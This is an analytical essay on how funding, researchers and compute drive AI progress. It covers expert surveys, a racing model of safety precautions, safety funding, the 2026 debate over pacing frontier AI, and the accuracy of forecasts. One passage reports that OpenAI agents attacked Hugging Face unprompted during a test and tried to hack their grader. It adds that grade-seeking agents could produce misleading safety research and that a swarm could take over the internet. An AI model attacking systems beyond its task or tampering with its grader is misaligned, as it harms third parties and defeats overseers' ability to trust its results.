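It was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of the NSF's research infrastructure. In September the NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years for an operations centre, according to Bruch (2026). The centre will coordinate the organisations that supply the computing and run the NSF's portal for users. Congress has not yet given the programme a permanent legal basis, although senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to do so this year,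 MeriTalk reports.

The five-year award equals about eight hours of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 ($35 million divided by $107 million a day). This comparison understates NAIRR's resources, because the award pays for running the programme and NAIRR's partners provide the chips.

A comparison of chips is possible for the UK's AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public supercomputers. Its Isambard-AI machine in Bristol opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which contains a processor roughly equal to an H100. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year:

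1,700,000/5,448 ≈ 312

OpenAI therefore had about 300 times as much computing power as Isambard-AI and was adding the equivalent of another Isambard-AI every day and a half. The European Union's AI factories combine public supercomputers with technical help for researchers and start-ups. The largest of these computers, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, or 1.4 per cent of OpenAI's capacity. Climate scientists and other researchers also use it.

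Grants are also getting harder to win. In the 2025 financial year, the NSF made about 20 per cent fewer new grants, although its total funding held steady, and the share of applications that succeeded fell from 26 to 19 per cent. These figures cover all the sciences the NSF funds.

Allen and Taufer report that median research spending at computing departments that award doctorates rose about 50 per cent between 2020 and 2025, or roughly 8 per cent a year, before adjusting for inflation. In the latest year, the 90th percentile jumped from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed.

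### Whether larger research organisations are more productive

If larger organisations produce more from each dollar, concentrating public money at the best-funded universities could speed up research. Research has increasing returns to scale if doubling all its inputs more than doubles its output, constant returns if output doubles, and decreasing returns if output grows by less than that.

AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* reviews eight studies of universities and countries. Both country-level studies found mostly increasing returns to scale. The study of all research and development found them in more than two-thirds of its sample, and the study of economics research found them in every country except the United States.

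The results for universities are mixed. Economics departments in the UK had constant returns, while Dutch universities had increasing, constant or decreasing returns depending on their specialism. Studies covering both research and teaching found roughly constant returns in Australia and England and decreasing returns in the United States.

AI Impacts suggests that an institution's productivity may rise with its size up to a point and then fall, perhaps because of bureaucracy. If so, a country could have too few universities even though most of them were too large. That would favour founding new research centres over expanding existing ones, but the evidence is too weak to base a budget on. Most of the studies rank each university or country against the most efficient ones in the sample, so at least one always counts as fully efficient, even if it wastes money. The results also depend on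 which inputs and outputs the researchers choose.

None of the eight studies is about AI, and they mostly measure output in papers, citations and patents. If two groups independently find the same method and both publish it, the number of papers doubles but the field gains only one new method. Constant returns in papers are therefore compatible with a parallelisation penalty as heavy as the one estimated for computer chess.

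The 611 academic institutions in Hao and colleagues' data averaged 7.9 foundation-model papers each, and the 163 companies averaged 8.7. Output varied enormously within both groups, and the averages aren't adjusted for staff or budgets, so they are only weak evidence on whether size helps.

### Whether academic money moves the frontier

Academic funding probably has little effect on the most capable models over a year or two. If governments stopped funding AI research tomorrow, the models of 2027 would hardly change, because companies have already hired the researchers and bought the chips they need to build them.

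Over a decade, the supply of people could matter much more. The number of new AI doctorates grew about 10.5 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024, while Anthropic's staff grew 2.7x a year. Companies can sustain such a difference only while they can find suitable people elsewhere. Suppose that they run out, so that their research staff grows only 10.5 per cent a year while spending on computing still grows 4x. With the weights from Anthropic's 2025 spending, research effort grows by

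4^0.59 × 1.105^0.41 ≈ 2.4

or 2.4x a year instead of 3.4x. If the returns to research are 1, growth in algorithmic efficiency eventually slows by the same amount. Douglas and Verstyuk's weight of 0.8 for researchers would imply a sharper fall, from 2.9x to 1.4x, though that weight is probably too high for AI companies.

An extra grant might not achieve much, even though universities as a whole play a large role in this example. Some of the money would pay for students whom a university would have trained anyway. Without the grant, companies could also train some researchers themselves, and AI systems could do the work of others. If AI systems take over most research tasks before 2032, students who start a doctorate next year may graduate into a field that needs far fewer of them.

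## What experts expect more money and researchers to do

Nobody has run an experiment to measure how much a sudden increase in funding or staff speeds up AI progress, so several groups have asked researchers and forecasters to guess. AI experts' forecasts are often unreliable, but researchers know things that spending figures leave out, such as how much of their time they spend waiting for chips.

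### Massive funding in 2009

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 participants at a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. All but four were doing AI research. The participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones, including passing a Turing test (conversing well enough to pass for a human) and doing Nobel-quality science. They then gave new dates assuming AGI research received massive funding.

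According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040, and assuming extra funding moved the dates by only a few years. But because of a typing error, some copies of the questionnaire gave the amount of extra funding as $100 billion and others as $1 billion, so the result mixes answers to two different questions.

The error matters because "a few years" is a reasonable answer for $1 billion but looks low for $100 billion. In the Jones model, reaching a given level of technology takes a fixed total of research, where each year counts as L^λ. Suppose that AI research would otherwise have grown 8 per cent a year, as the number of AI papers did, and that the milestone was 31 years away. If new money multiplies L^λ by m, the milestone arrives after t years, where

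m × (e^(0.4 × 0.08 × t) − 1) = e^(0.4 × 0.08 × 31) − 1

The US National Science Foundation spent an estimated $56 million on AI in 2011. $1 billion is 18 times that amount, and $100 billion is 1,800 times. With *GATE*'s elasticity of 0.14, m is 1.5 for $1 billion and 2.9 for $100 billion, so the milestone arrives about 7 years sooner in the first case and 16 in the second. But the foundation was only one source of funding. If the field's total budget was ten times as large, the gains fall to about 2 years and 12 years.

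The respondents had reasons to expect less than such a formula implies. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article about the survey, reports that many of them argued AGI needs theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. The article gives the amount of funding as $100 billion a year. Several respondents thought massive funding would slow research because scholars would spend their time on making money and administration. Others would rather give modest grants to many groups than fund one crash programme. They pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had plenty of money but followed a single approach and failed.

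Goertzel and colleagues consider this scepticism sincere because these researchers would have gained most from more funding. This reasoning isn't certain, since a crash programme might have funded their rivals' approaches instead. Their advice to spread the money makes sense, because groups trying different ideas would face a smaller parallelisation penalty.

### Halving each input

A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, asked about the past instead of the future. In October 2023 they contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 per cent, responded. Each person saw only some of the questions. One question was how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if only half as much of a given input had been available. It covered five inputs: researcher effort, the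 falling cost of computing, effort spent on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, but that all five inputs had contributed substantially. The averages appear only in a chart, and individual answers varied widely. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0 per cent or 100 per cent. An answer of 100 per cent would mean, for example, that AI would have made no progress with half as many researchers.

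Computing costs may have ranked first partly because of how the question was worded. Respondents imagined half the amount of each other input, but for computing they imagined costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale, so a hundredfold fall in price would become a tenfold fall. If the price of computing halves every two years, a dollar buys 32 times as much after a decade. With the smaller fall, it buys only 5.7 times as much, less than a fifth of the computing power.

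The worked example in which λ and β are both 0.5 shows how much this distinction can matter. Efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so efficiency doubles almost 16 times in a decade. If effort is always half as large but still triples every year, efficiency finishes the decade one doubling behind, a loss of about 6 per cent of the doublings. If effort instead grows 1.7x a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, efficiency finishes six doublings behind, a loss of 38 per cent. Respondents could therefore have given computing costs a higher number even if they considered computing no more important than researchers.

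The 6 per cent figure also suggests that respondents overestimated the effect of halving researcher effort, if they thought it would have prevented a substantial part of the decade's progress. But they may have imagined slower growth in the number of researchers, which would bring their answers closer to the model's.

The share of people working in industry was only 61 per cent as large among respondents as among those who didn't reply. The answers may therefore underrepresent the views of researchers who have seen what large budgets can do.

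AI Impacts describes the fourth survey in its series in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The description covers the pace of progress and the nature and impacts of advanced AI, but does not make clear whether the survey repeated the question about halving inputs.

### Counting the same cause twice

Adding up the answers for the five inputs would exaggerate their combined effect, because the inputs overlap. Funding pays for researchers, computing power and datasets. A respondent who imagines half the funding probably also imagines fewer researchers and chips, and then counts those losses again when asked about researchers and computing.

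With the weights from Anthropic's 2025 spending, 0.59 for computing and 0.41 for staff, the Cobb–Douglas formula gives these losses:

| Input cut by half | Loss of research effort |
|---|---|
| Staff only | 25% |
| Computing power only | 34% |
| Funding (half the staff and half the computing power) | 50% |

The three losses add up to more than 100 per cent, although each is correct by itself. The first two already account for everything the lost funding would have paid for.

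Algorithms cause a similar problem. Researchers produce better algorithms using computing power and data, so algorithms are closer to an output than an input. A respondent who thinks that half of all progress depends on algorithms and half on researchers may be crediting both for the same discoveries.

The effects of clearly distinct inputs can also overlap. If researchers and computing power are strong complements, losing half of either one, or half of both, could halve the amount of research done. Asking people to divide 100 per cent of the credit among the inputs would make their answers add up, but the division would be arbitrary because each input is useless without the other.

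### Unlimited computing power

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) and received 164 complete responses. They asked participants how much faster AI would progress if all researchers had unlimited computing power, and 51.2 per cent expected the pace to at least double.

Nearly half therefore expected less than a doubling, even with unlimited chips. These answers make sense only if something else quickly becomes the limit. In the CES example with a σ of 0.5, research effort could at most double, which would speed up progress by only 32 per cent if λ is 0.4.

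However, the question doesn't separate research from training. Unlimited computing power would let developers test every idea at full scale, but it would also let them train far larger models with existing methods. Someone who expected a huge gain might have been thinking mainly of those larger models, so their answer is weak evidence about whether a shortage of chips is slowing the search for better methods.

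The answers to a related question are also a reason for caution. Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed participants a chart in which the computing used to train leading AI systems had been doubling every 3.5 months. In their combined forecast, this trend had a better than 75 per cent chance of continuing for ten years. Ten years of such growth would increase the computing used about 20-billion-fold, so few participants probably worked out what their answers implied.

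### Abundant AI labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a sudden increase in labour. In the hypothetical scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee of a company. The copies have the same skills as the employee but think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much intellectual labour. The company's computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at the usual rate, and the company has enough extra chips to run the copies.

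The researchers estimated how quickly the company would make progress that would otherwise take several years. Forethought summarises their answers as a pace 2 to 20 times faster, though the lowest estimate was 1.5. These speed-ups follow from the times they gave:

| Researcher | Over 3 to 5 years of normal progress | Over 10 or more years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 2x to 3x |
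| 2 | 3.3x | no estimate |
| 3 | no estimate | 20x |
| 4 | 10x | 2.5x to 3.3x |
| 5 | 3x | 5x to 10x |

If labour were the only limit, thinking 30 times as fast would by itself make research 30 times as fast. Every answer was lower, mainly because most of the researchers expected experiments to become the bottleneck. One said that experiments at their company were already waiting for computing power.

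The estimates are roughly what the data on research would suggest. Using labour's weight of 0.41 and a λ of 0.4, 900 times as much labour speeds up research by a factor of

900^(0.41 × 0.4) ≈ 3

This calculation treats faster thinking as equivalent to having more people. That probably makes the result too low, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate a colleague's work. If σ were 0.5, the same labour would speed up research by only 1.3x, less than any of the five expected. They expected computing power to limit research, but less than it would if it were a strong complement to labour.

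Much of the disagreement was about how much more AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips. Researcher 3 thought that better allocation of staff and computing could speed up a project 10 to 100 times, while Researcher 5 expected a 5 per cent gain. Estimates of the gain from eliminating every bug ranged from 5 per cent to fivefold. Small experiments would benefit most, since writing the code accounts for much of their cost, but one researcher warned that some techniques work only at large scale.

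Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to fade over a longer period, as it would if the company used up the easy improvements first. Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow. One interviewee suggested that a company short of computing power would use some of its AI labour to earn money for more chips, which would eventually relax the scenario's limit.

Forethought found the five through its interviewers' professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research work, so none of the five had worked with them at scale.

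A broader group was more doubtful about a larger acceleration. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 299 respondents judged the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Twenty-nine per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Their answers don't contradict those of the five researchers, because they were judging technology as a whole, much of which depends on factories and physical experiments.

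### The chance of a threefold acceleration

The Forethought researchers assumed that AI could already do all the work. In a pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely a large acceleration is in the next few years. They asked eight experts in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on earlier forecasting questions.

The participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters.

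This is a demanding standard. If effective compute normally grows 12x a year, because training compute grows 4x and algorithmic efficiency 3x, it increases about 3 million-fold in six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow about 1,700x a year. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate significantly. If training compute kept growing 4x a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 430x a year, or 5.5 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. With a λ of 0.4, that would immediately require about 70 times as much research effort, far more than hiring could provide.

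The participants expected AI labour to make a difference but disagreed about how much. When METR asked them to assume that AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median probability of the acceleration rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5 per cent. When the participants assumed instead that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts considered the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

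With so few participants, one or two people can move a median considerably. Some participants also seem to have interpreted the acceleration differently than METR intended. The acceleration would also be hard to measure, because its definition relies on a hypothetical panel that compares models by their economic value and estimates how much more compute the older methods would have needed.

The deadline may also have kept the probabilities low. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so someone could expect AI to triple the pace of progress eventually and still answer no.

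## How faster growth in research changes the risks

AI systems keep improving while people build safeguards for them, so faster research leaves less time to find one system's faults before a more capable system replaces it. Faster research can also lead companies to skip precautions to avoid falling behind, and it can give a few people very powerful systems before governments know how to supervise them.

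### Less time to build safeguards

Suppose that safety researchers need a year to develop a test for dangerous behaviour. If time horizons double every seven months, then by the time the test is ready the best systems can do tasks

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

times as long as when the work began. If horizons double every four months, the tasks are 2^(12/4) = 8 times as long. A test designed for systems that manage two-hour tasks would then have to deal with systems that manage 16-hour tasks. To fall no further behind than at the slower pace, the researchers would have to finish in just under seven months.

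Extra funding alone probably wouldn't cause such a large change. In *GATE*, doubling research budgets speeds up software progress by only about 10 per cent. Even if time horizons also grew 10 per cent faster, they would double every 6.4 months instead of every seven, and by the end of the year-long test, systems would have 3.7 times the original horizon. If research effort itself doubled and λ were 0.5, they would have 5.4 times the original horizon.

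Tests that rely on a person reading everything the system did become harder to carry out as tasks get longer. Other safeguards, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons, may work just as well on a more capable model.

Faster progress also gives safety researchers better systems to study. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

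### Money and people in safety research

By rough estimates, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 did non-technical safety work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. *GATE* assumed there were 50,000 AI software researchers worldwide at the start of 2025, or about 83 for every technical safety researcher. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the 50,000 is a modelling assumption and some people may belong in both groups.

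Footnotes to the *AI safety funder bulletin* give 2026 figures for several donors. Longview, which advises donors, shows a total on its website that rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of the year. At that pace it would direct about $354 million in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. These amounts total about $480 million, which is less than Anthropic's computing bill for five days in the third quarter. The sum excludes other large donors, and some of the money may go to causes other than AI safety.

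It also leaves out what AI companies themselves spend on safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks, but he gives no figure there. If the fraction is even a tenth, Anthropic spends more on safety than all three donors combined.

Donations to AI safety have grown quickly by most standards. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to give money where it does the most good, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Growth from that to $480 million in seven years is about 1.4x a year, whereas Anthropic's spending on computing has grown 4x a year.

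Even if safety research grew as fast as other AI research, it would stay as far behind in relative terms as it is now. If 600 safety researchers and 50,000 other researchers both double, there are still about 83 other researchers for each safety researcher, and the difference in numbers grows from 49,400 to 98,800. Closing the gap requires safety research to grow faster than other research for years. If the number of safety researchers tripled every year while the number of other researchers doubled, the ratio would take about five years to fall to ten to one. Nobody knows what ratio would be enough, and safety may need far fewer people than capabilities do.

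The Jones model gives a reason to expect a lot from additional safety researchers. In the model, permanently doubling a field's research effort eventually brings its results forward by however long that effort would otherwise have taken to double. Technical safety research took three years to double. Research effort that grows 3.4x a year, as in the rough calculation for Anthropic, doubles in about seven months. Doubling both would therefore eventually bring safety results forward by three years and capability results by about seven months. But this difference appears slowly. If λ and β are both 0.5, safety results are only about five months ahead after the first year, and capability results about three.

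Adding researchers of any kind can also help find flaws in AI models. People who train a model notice when it misbehaves, and outside researchers can find faults that its developers missed. But a company decides what its staff work on, and it may not prioritize fixing faults that customers never notice.

### Whether safety research also speeds up AI

The best-known example of safety research that made AI more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it to get AI systems to do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT, which brought a lot of money into the industry.

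This famous case means that a donor who pays for safety research may also be paying for faster progress. But one case isn't enough to judge what safety research usually does. A better defence against model theft, for example, probably adds nothing to what the model can do.

A company that wants to be both safe and successful has a similar problem. Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field.

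### Competition between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

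A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Winning depends mostly on capability when μ is high, but a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions when μ is low.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

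s·e/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(e·n)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, and μ and e both equal to 1, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams and the same values, it is 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They give these chances of disaster:

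| μ | e | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less enmity makes every case safer, and more competitors make nearly every case more dangerous. Surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities also increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts precautions, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1.

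Research funding isn't part of the model, but it could affect the result by paying for new competitors or helping existing ones catch up. Leads are already short. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because several of the assumptions don't match the industry. The model ends with the first powerful AI, but real companies release one AI system after another and can learn from failures. It counts only the winner's mistakes, although a company in third place can also cause a disaster. It also leaves out governments. In an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, one reader suggested adding a regulator.

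The assumption that precautions always slow a team down is the most doubtful. A participant in the same discussion argued that a team may have to make its AI safe in some respects for it to work at all, and the history of learning from human feedback supports this. Amodei also believes that companies can compete on safety, in what he calls a race to the top. He asks new employees who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic benefits from this story, but it is plausible because AI companies pay so much for researchers. Companies have less incentive to take precautions that recruits and customers can't see.

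### Powerful systems in few hands

Faster research would speed up some things more than others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, which needs slow experiments. They also expect human decisions and political institutions to lag behind.

To show why that matters, they imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy decides how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in 20 minutes. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

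During such a period, whoever controls the best AI systems could gain power over everyone else before laws are updated to prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres across democratic countries and making sure many parties have access to the most capable AI.

Wide access conflicts with another safeguard, keeping dangerous abilities away from the public. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from release. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would also leave a company's staff with systems that nobody else could use and few outsiders could test.

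Governments can sometimes act quickly. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of American officials' findings. But controls on releases do little to limit how a company uses a model internally, which is where AI systems speed up research.

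### AI systems as safety researchers

If AI systems speed up capability research, they can speed up safety research too. Amodei expects them to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. A company could also move AI labour from one kind of research to the other in a day, whereas hiring hundreds of safety researchers takes years.

Speeding up safety research as much as AI progress wouldn't be enough for safeguards to keep up, because some steps still depend on people. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months of research and three months of human decisions, and AI makes both safety research and AI progress three times as fast. The safeguard would then take six months instead of twelve, but time horizons would double every 2.3 months instead of every seven. By the time the safeguard was finished, time horizons would be 5.9 times their original length, compared with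 3.3 times without the speedup.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results it can check easily, and many safety results are hard to check. If a test finds no sign of deception, the system may be honest or the test may have missed something.

AIs that do safety research might even have the faults they are supposed to find. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked. According to Amodei, they also tried to hack into the system that graded them. Agents that mainly pursued high grades might produce safety research that looked convincing but was wrong. People can reduce this danger by checking the work, which again takes time.

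MacAskill and Moorhouse object more broadly to leaving the problem to future AI. They argue that some dangers will arise before anyone has a trustworthy system that can deal with them, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only before such a system exists.

### The dispute over slowing down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The signatories' reason for involving governments resembles the racing model. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down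 alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei published his own proposal the same month. He worried that AI had started to speed up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

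He proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development.

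In November, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

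These delays are small compared with the pace of progress. If the best models gain 16 ECI points a year, they gain about two in six weeks. The effect of the waiting period depends on how often new models appear. Suppose a new model arrives every three months and scores four points more than the last. By Cunningham and colleagues' generous estimate that each point adds 9 per cent to research effort, each new model makes research effort about 1.4 times as large. With a 14-day wait, researchers use the older model for 14 of every 91 days, which lowers research effort by about 5 per cent. With a λ of 0.4, this slows algorithmic progress by about 2 per cent. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 8 to 13 per cent.

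Outsiders also have trouble checking what Anthropic did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company is the only source for both the original and new training dates, and that it decides which research is exempt from the 14-day wait as safety work. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the October stock-market filing mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

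Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they had enough access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants much stronger limits and doubts that the laboratories are providing the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Judging by the racing model, evaluators who confirm that rivals are taking precautions could make every company more willing to do the same, but if they also revealed how close the rivals were, they could make the race more dangerous.

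A slowdown could also make later progress more sudden. If laboratories stopped training frontier models for a year but continued to buy chips and improve their methods, they could then add a year's growth in effective compute, about 12-fold, in one step. That would add about 16 ECI points. Without the pause, the gain would have come through several models, and researchers could have looked for faults in each. Limiting how fast developers may scale up after the pause would prevent most of the jump. Slowing chip purchases during the pause would too, but that is much harder to arrange.

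Some people reject any deliberate slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump did so after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei himself opposes a complete pause. He considers it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and doesn't want to delay the medical benefits. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

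Mowshowitz agrees that China matters but thinks America's lead is large enough to allow more caution. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, because the fear of losing to China would then no longer apply.

It may be hard to persuade China to join a slowdown on the terms Amodei proposes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he wants tighter restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that the United States keeps its lead during a slowdown. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Much of Beijing's objection is to the same restrictions that would make a slowdown acceptable to Washington. The two governments have set up a hotline for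 reporting AI incidents, but a limit on research is far harder to agree on.

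## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Governments have to decide whether to act on warnings like Amodei's before they know if he is right. Their best guide is how earlier forecasts turned out, both about AI and about technology in general.

### Long-range technology forecasts

In a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser examined forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is hard to learn much from their record. Many are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to check.

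Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities, which makes them hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed to be 50 per cent sure, but badly if they claimed 90 per cent. There is usually no simple rule, such as extending the previous trend, to compare the forecasts with, so nobody can tell whether the correct ones were difficult. Muehlhauser found that few forecasters had a strong incentive to be accurate, that the data needed to check forecasts is sometimes missing, and that few studies can explain why one method did better than another. Even a good study may cover questions unlike the ones a grant-maker faces.

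Vagueness also makes it easy to claim success. The futurist Ray Kurzweil says that 86 per cent of his predictions were accurate. The blogger Dan Luu quotes a count that lists 115 of 147 predictions (78 per cent) as correct. Adding 12 predictions that the count lists separately brings the figure to 86 per cent.

The best-known set of old forecasts comes from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 per cent had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field.

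Albright's explanation is that the cost and capability of computers were already following steady trends in 1967. Some computing forecasts were also fairly safe, such as "pervasive business use of computers", which was one of the four best-rated. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts predicted human hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave them chances of roughly 17 to 83 per cent. They must therefore have put the main 100 above 83 per cent.

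Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report better results. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts they knew enough about, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and communications, and 0.65 for those about weapons, protection and vehicles.

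The grading was generous in some ways. A technology counted if any developed country had a fully tested prototype, sold it commercially or used it experimentally. The study also ignored technologies that nobody had forecast. But it came out in 2018, so a few failed forecasts still had time to come true.

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with an earlier analysis of technology forecasts, in which about 38 per cent of those up to ten years ahead succeeded and only 14 per cent of longer ones did. But the earlier analysis tested whether forecasts got the date roughly right, which is much harder than predicting that something will exist. It counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020, even if it had arrived in 1998.

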